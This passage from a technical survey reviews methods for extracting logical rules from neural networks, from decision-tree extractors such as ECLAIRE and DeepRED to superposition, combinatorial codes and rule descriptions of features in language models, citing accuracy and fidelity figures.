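Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical baseline. The improved DeepRED uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5. The baseline trains C5.0 only on the inputs and the network's outputs. Their XOR data have ten inputs between 0 and 1, of which only the first two matter. The two tumor tasks use gene activity in breast cancers, and MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics.

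| Data | DeepRED fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | Baseline fidelity | DeepRED rules | ECLAIRE rules | Baseline rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% | 91.4% | 53.0% | 9,150 | 87 | 1 |
| Tumor receptor status | 92.3% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 4,141 | 48 | 22 |
| Tumor tissue type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 599 | 30 | 13 |
| MAGIC | 81.0% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 5,143 | 396 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 263 | 1,485 | 151 |
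| Letters | 4.1% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 16,203 | 1,219 | 468 |

ECLAIRE took 4 seconds on XOR and 49 minutes on MiniBooNE, compared with 391 seconds and 66 minutes for DeepRED. On XOR, the standard deviation of DeepRED's rule count was about 16,000, larger than the mean, while ECLAIRE's was 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the substitution, which multiplies small differences between trees. They had to stop DeepRED's trees from splitting any group smaller than 30 percent of the data to make it finish on the letters dataset, and its rules were then hardly better than guessing among the 26 letters.

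The comparison with the baseline is less favorable. On four of the six tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was higher by two percentage points or less, and it used two to ten times as many rules. It did worse than the baseline on the letters. The hidden layers helped a great deal only on XOR, and part of that gap may be due to the choice of tree learner. C5.0 found no rules there, but a tree from another program, Weka, later reached 84.4 percent accuracy on the same kind of data without using a network.

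### xDNN(ASP)

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) learns rules layer by layer, as DeepRED does, but leaves out the substitution. It produces a logic program, which is a list of rules in which the conclusion of one can be a condition of another. The program's size grows in proportion to the network's.

Their worked example is a network for XOR with two inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The program uses only one unit from each layer, here called u and v:

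- The answer is 0 if v is at most −0.372, and otherwise 1.
- v is at most −0.372 if u is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- u is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

| Inputs | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The program is correct for all four inputs, but its second rule cannot be a translation of v. Unit v applies tanh, which always rises, to a weighted sum, so raising u alone can push v in only one direction. Under the rule, however, v is low when u is low, high when u is in the middle, and low again when u is high. The other three units of the first layer must produce part of this pattern in the network. The tree left them out because u was enough to tell the four cases apart. A rule learned from activations thus describes which values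 occur together, which can differ from how one value produces another.

Trieu and Son tested networks with one hidden layer on the XOR data with ten inputs. The networks were 95.1 to 96.3 percent accurate, and the programs 92.6 to 94.0 percent. When the answer depended on the XOR of three inputs, the networks reached 90 to 92 percent and the programs 81 to 83 percent. Trieu and Son give no running times. What they call fidelity compares the two accuracies, not the individual answers, so a network that is right in 91.9 percent of cases and a program that is right in 83.4 percent could agree on anywhere from 75.3 to 91.5 percent of inputs.

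The program was still useful for simplifying the network. Counting how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules suggested that few of the 128 units mattered. A new network with ten units was just as accurate.

Such rules can sometimes be proven as well as tested. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) learns decision trees from the activations of one layer and passes the best rules to a solver, which tries to prove that they hold for every input in a given region. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region, if necessary to a single example, where the proof always succeeds. A proven rule may therefore cover very little, and checking rules is co-NP-complete in general. In a network for handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 specified whether 15 of a layer's 32 units were on or off. It was right for 94.7 percent of the new images it applied to, but it applied to only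 18.4 percent of the 2s. A rule for the digit 5 covered 78.2 percent of the 5s without error, but it used the ten-unit last layer and amounts to little more than checking that unit 5 is high and the others are not.

In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract rules without trees. They train a smaller copy of the network in which each unit learns the shape of its own activation function, and split the function where it changes from rising to falling. The resulting rules lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but they describe the copy, not the original network.

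### More features than units

All these methods produce rules about single units, and a reader can learn nothing about the task from such rules even when they are exact. This happens in superposition, when a network represents more features than it has units. According to the definition in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), each feature then has its own pattern of activity across the layer, and the layer's activity is approximately the sum of the patterns of the features present. The 1990s debate about distributed representations concerned the same difficulty.

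Suppose a network has to pass on six unrelated facts about a short text through four hidden units. The text may be in French (A), mention a snake (B), contain a date (C), ask a question (D), be about chess (E) or quote a poem (F). Each fact switches on a different pair of units:

| Hidden unit | Exact formula |
|---|---|
| h₁ | A OR B OR C |
| h₂ | A OR D OR E |
| h₃ | B OR D OR F |
| h₄ | C OR E OR F |

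The next layer has one output for each fact. The output for A comes on when h₁ and h₂ are both on, the output for B when h₁ and h₃ are, and so on. If at most one fact is true of any text, all six outputs are always correct.

Every unit here is a threshold unit with an exact, short formula. But "the text is in French, mentions a snake or contains a date" isn't a concept anyone would use, and no output depends on it alone. Substitution gives the exact formula for the first output:

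A OR ((B OR C) AND (D OR E)).

This is even a read-once formula, but everything after the A is interference. The interference has no effect when the facts occur one at a time, but four of the 15 texts with exactly two facts switch the output on by mistake. A reader who has only the weights can't tell which part of the formula the network is meant to compute, because that depends on which facts occur together in real texts.

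Larger layers have room for far more features. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, but using all of them would cause too much interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports that Hänni and colleagues (2024) built networks with layers d units wide that emulate sparse Boolean circuits up to roughly d^1.5 wide, using extra layers to remove the interference.

### Codes in the weights

If the logic is spread over groups of units, an extractor could look for the groups. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did this for networks they trained on Boolean formulas, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They call the set of units that computes a feature its code. To compute x₃ AND x₆, for example, a network can give both inputs positive weights to the same few ReLU units, each with a negative bias. These units all compute the same AND, and the next layer adds their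 outputs. Codes for different features may share units as long as the overlap is small.

In one experiment, a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output learned an OR of eight ANDs, each with two inputs. Unit 4 responded to four of the ANDs. On its own, it looks roughly like "at least two of these eight inputs", which 28 pairs of inputs satisfy, though only four of those pairs are in the formula. The network distinguishes these pairs by using several units. The inputs x₃ and x₁₁, which form one of the ANDs, share a code of six units, while x₃ and x₄, which are not in the same AND, share only two of those units. Other hidden units have negative weights to the output and activate mainly when one input of a pair is present without the other.

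Adler and colleagues could read the formula from the first layer's weights without running the network. They paired each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size across all hidden units. They tested this on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, the method almost always recovered every pair. It relies on knowing in advance that the formula consists of pairs.

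A different network had to detect four 1s in a row among 128 inputs, without any formula in its training. It also formed codes, with about 13 units for each possible position, and two codes shared 2.4 units on average. Using only these codes, Adler and colleagues correctly determined whether there was a run of four in about 93 percent of cases and found its exact positions in 83 percent. The network itself was wrong in less than 2 percent of cases, so the codes explain most but not all of its behavior.

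The networks stopped learning accurately when the codes no longer fit. With 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each, a hidden unit can take part in a code if all four of its weights are positive. Roughly half of the units had positive weights to the output, and about half of their incoming weights were positive. With j hidden units and k ANDs, this leaves room for about

(j/2 · 32/2) / 4k = 2j/k

coding units per AND. Errors began to accumulate when this number fell to between 1.5 and 2, which happens when there are about as many ANDs as hidden units. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had a "Plan B" for larger formulas.

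These networks therefore shared units among features but did not compute more features than they had units, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that a formula can be recovered from overlapping codes, but not yet when superposition is unavoidable. Almost all the experiments used a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose decoding one layer at a time, using the features found in one layer to interpret the weights of the next. This worked for undoing a known scrambling of the inputs, but how to do it after a layer of ReLU units is still an open problem.

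Later experiments on small networks have produced mixed results. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses read-once formulas made of four-input ANDs, which let researchers increase superposition by adding ANDs or reduce it by adding units. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, which means 4,950 outputs for 100 inputs. These networks learned dense circuits rather than small separate codes. The network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) did learn sparse codes like those Hänni and colleagues had proposed. The paper calls the match "suggestive rather than exact", because the theory is about Boolean ANDs and the network computes ReLU functions of continuous inputs.

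### Rules inside language models

Language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary units with layers of attention heads. An attention head lets the model use information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) when it processes the current one. To deal with superposition, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, and they can replace units in logical rules.

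Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted such rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Their basic rule has the form "if this feature occurred earlier and that one occurs now, then the output feature is on". For example, one feature in the first layer turns on at "then" if "If" came earlier. The weights show which pairs of features attract attention and which of them raise the output. The description of an output feature is an OR of such rules, which makes it a DNF.

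About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most of the features well. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

Two further kinds of rule were needed, one for suppression and one for counting. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a distracting word can draw it away and switch a feature off. For example, one feature marks the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Its formula therefore needs a NOT, which people would hardly notice by looking at examples where the feature is on. Friedman and colleagues' figures for how common such suppression is range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Other features depend on how many times a word appears. One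 becomes stronger when "games" appears several times, much as an M-of-N rule depends on the number of true literals.

The rules for higher layers refer to features of the layer below, so substitution would again make the number of rules explode. If a feature has 100 rules with two conditions each, and each condition has 100 rules of its own, a single substitution step produces a million rules. Friedman and colleagues also leave out the layers of ordinary units between the attention layers.

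In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for short rules that predict a language model's final decision. They used small models trained to classify texts, such as reviews as positive or negative. Their method translates the model's internal activity into words from its vocabulary, and each word gives a variable that is true if the word appears in this translation. The variable "worse" can therefore be true even if the text does not contain the word. On six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable matched 76.7 percent of the model's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables matched 88.8 percent. On five of the tasks, 16 internal variables reached 91.6 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for 32 words taken from the text itself.

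The rules were less reliable when the models were wrong, repeating the mistake on 66.2 percent of 281 misclassified texts. They also begin with the internal variables and do not explain how the models compute "worse" from the text.

In Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, the rules are small circuits that monitor a language model, Gemma-2-9B, by combining features from sparse autoencoders. One of their three construction methods translates a threshold unit exactly:

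1. Train a threshold unit on a few features, each of which is either on or off.
2. Round its weights to integers.
3. Convert it into an equivalent circuit of logic gates with software for designing computer chips.
4. Replace gates by 0, by 1 or by one of their inputs wherever this costs the least accuracy, until the circuit is small enough.

Over 24 tasks, the best circuits used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates and were 80.5 percent accurate. A weighted sum that could draw on 16,000 features reached 81.7 percent using only the last word and one layer. Under the same restriction, the circuits were 7.6 points less accurate than the weighted sum. The circuits predict the correct label for a text, not what the model will do with it. They show that short formulas over features can be useful, but they do not translate any part of Gemma.

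### The dispute over large models

Adler and colleagues suspect that approximate Boolean formulas underlie many complex computations, which look inscrutable only because the codes overlap. On this view, the right units of analysis would make decompositional extraction possible again. They regard sparse autoencoders as an approximate way to find such units, but hope to find them in the weights instead, because an autoencoder can omit parts of what the original network does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests that extractors may even be able to keep using single units, since a small share of them can account for a given behavior. But its descriptions of the units are far from exact formulas; one is "the word 'that' in definitions and explanations".

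There are also good reasons to expect that a large model has no compact formula. Specifying one threshold function of n inputs takes roughly n² bits, so a typical unit with 4,096 binary inputs would need a description of about two megabytes in any language, whatever its connectives. Better units of analysis help only if training produces atypical networks, whose weights contain much less information than they could. Exact formulas exist for ReLU networks, but they can be longer than the networks themselves.

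Adler and colleagues' networks were unusual in this sense because their data came from a short formula. Nobody knows whether language data does too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of variables from 2 to 16 reduced disagreement with the model only from 18.9 to 11.2 percent. If the remaining decisions depend on many small influences, a short rule can be right most of the time even though every exact formula is enormous.
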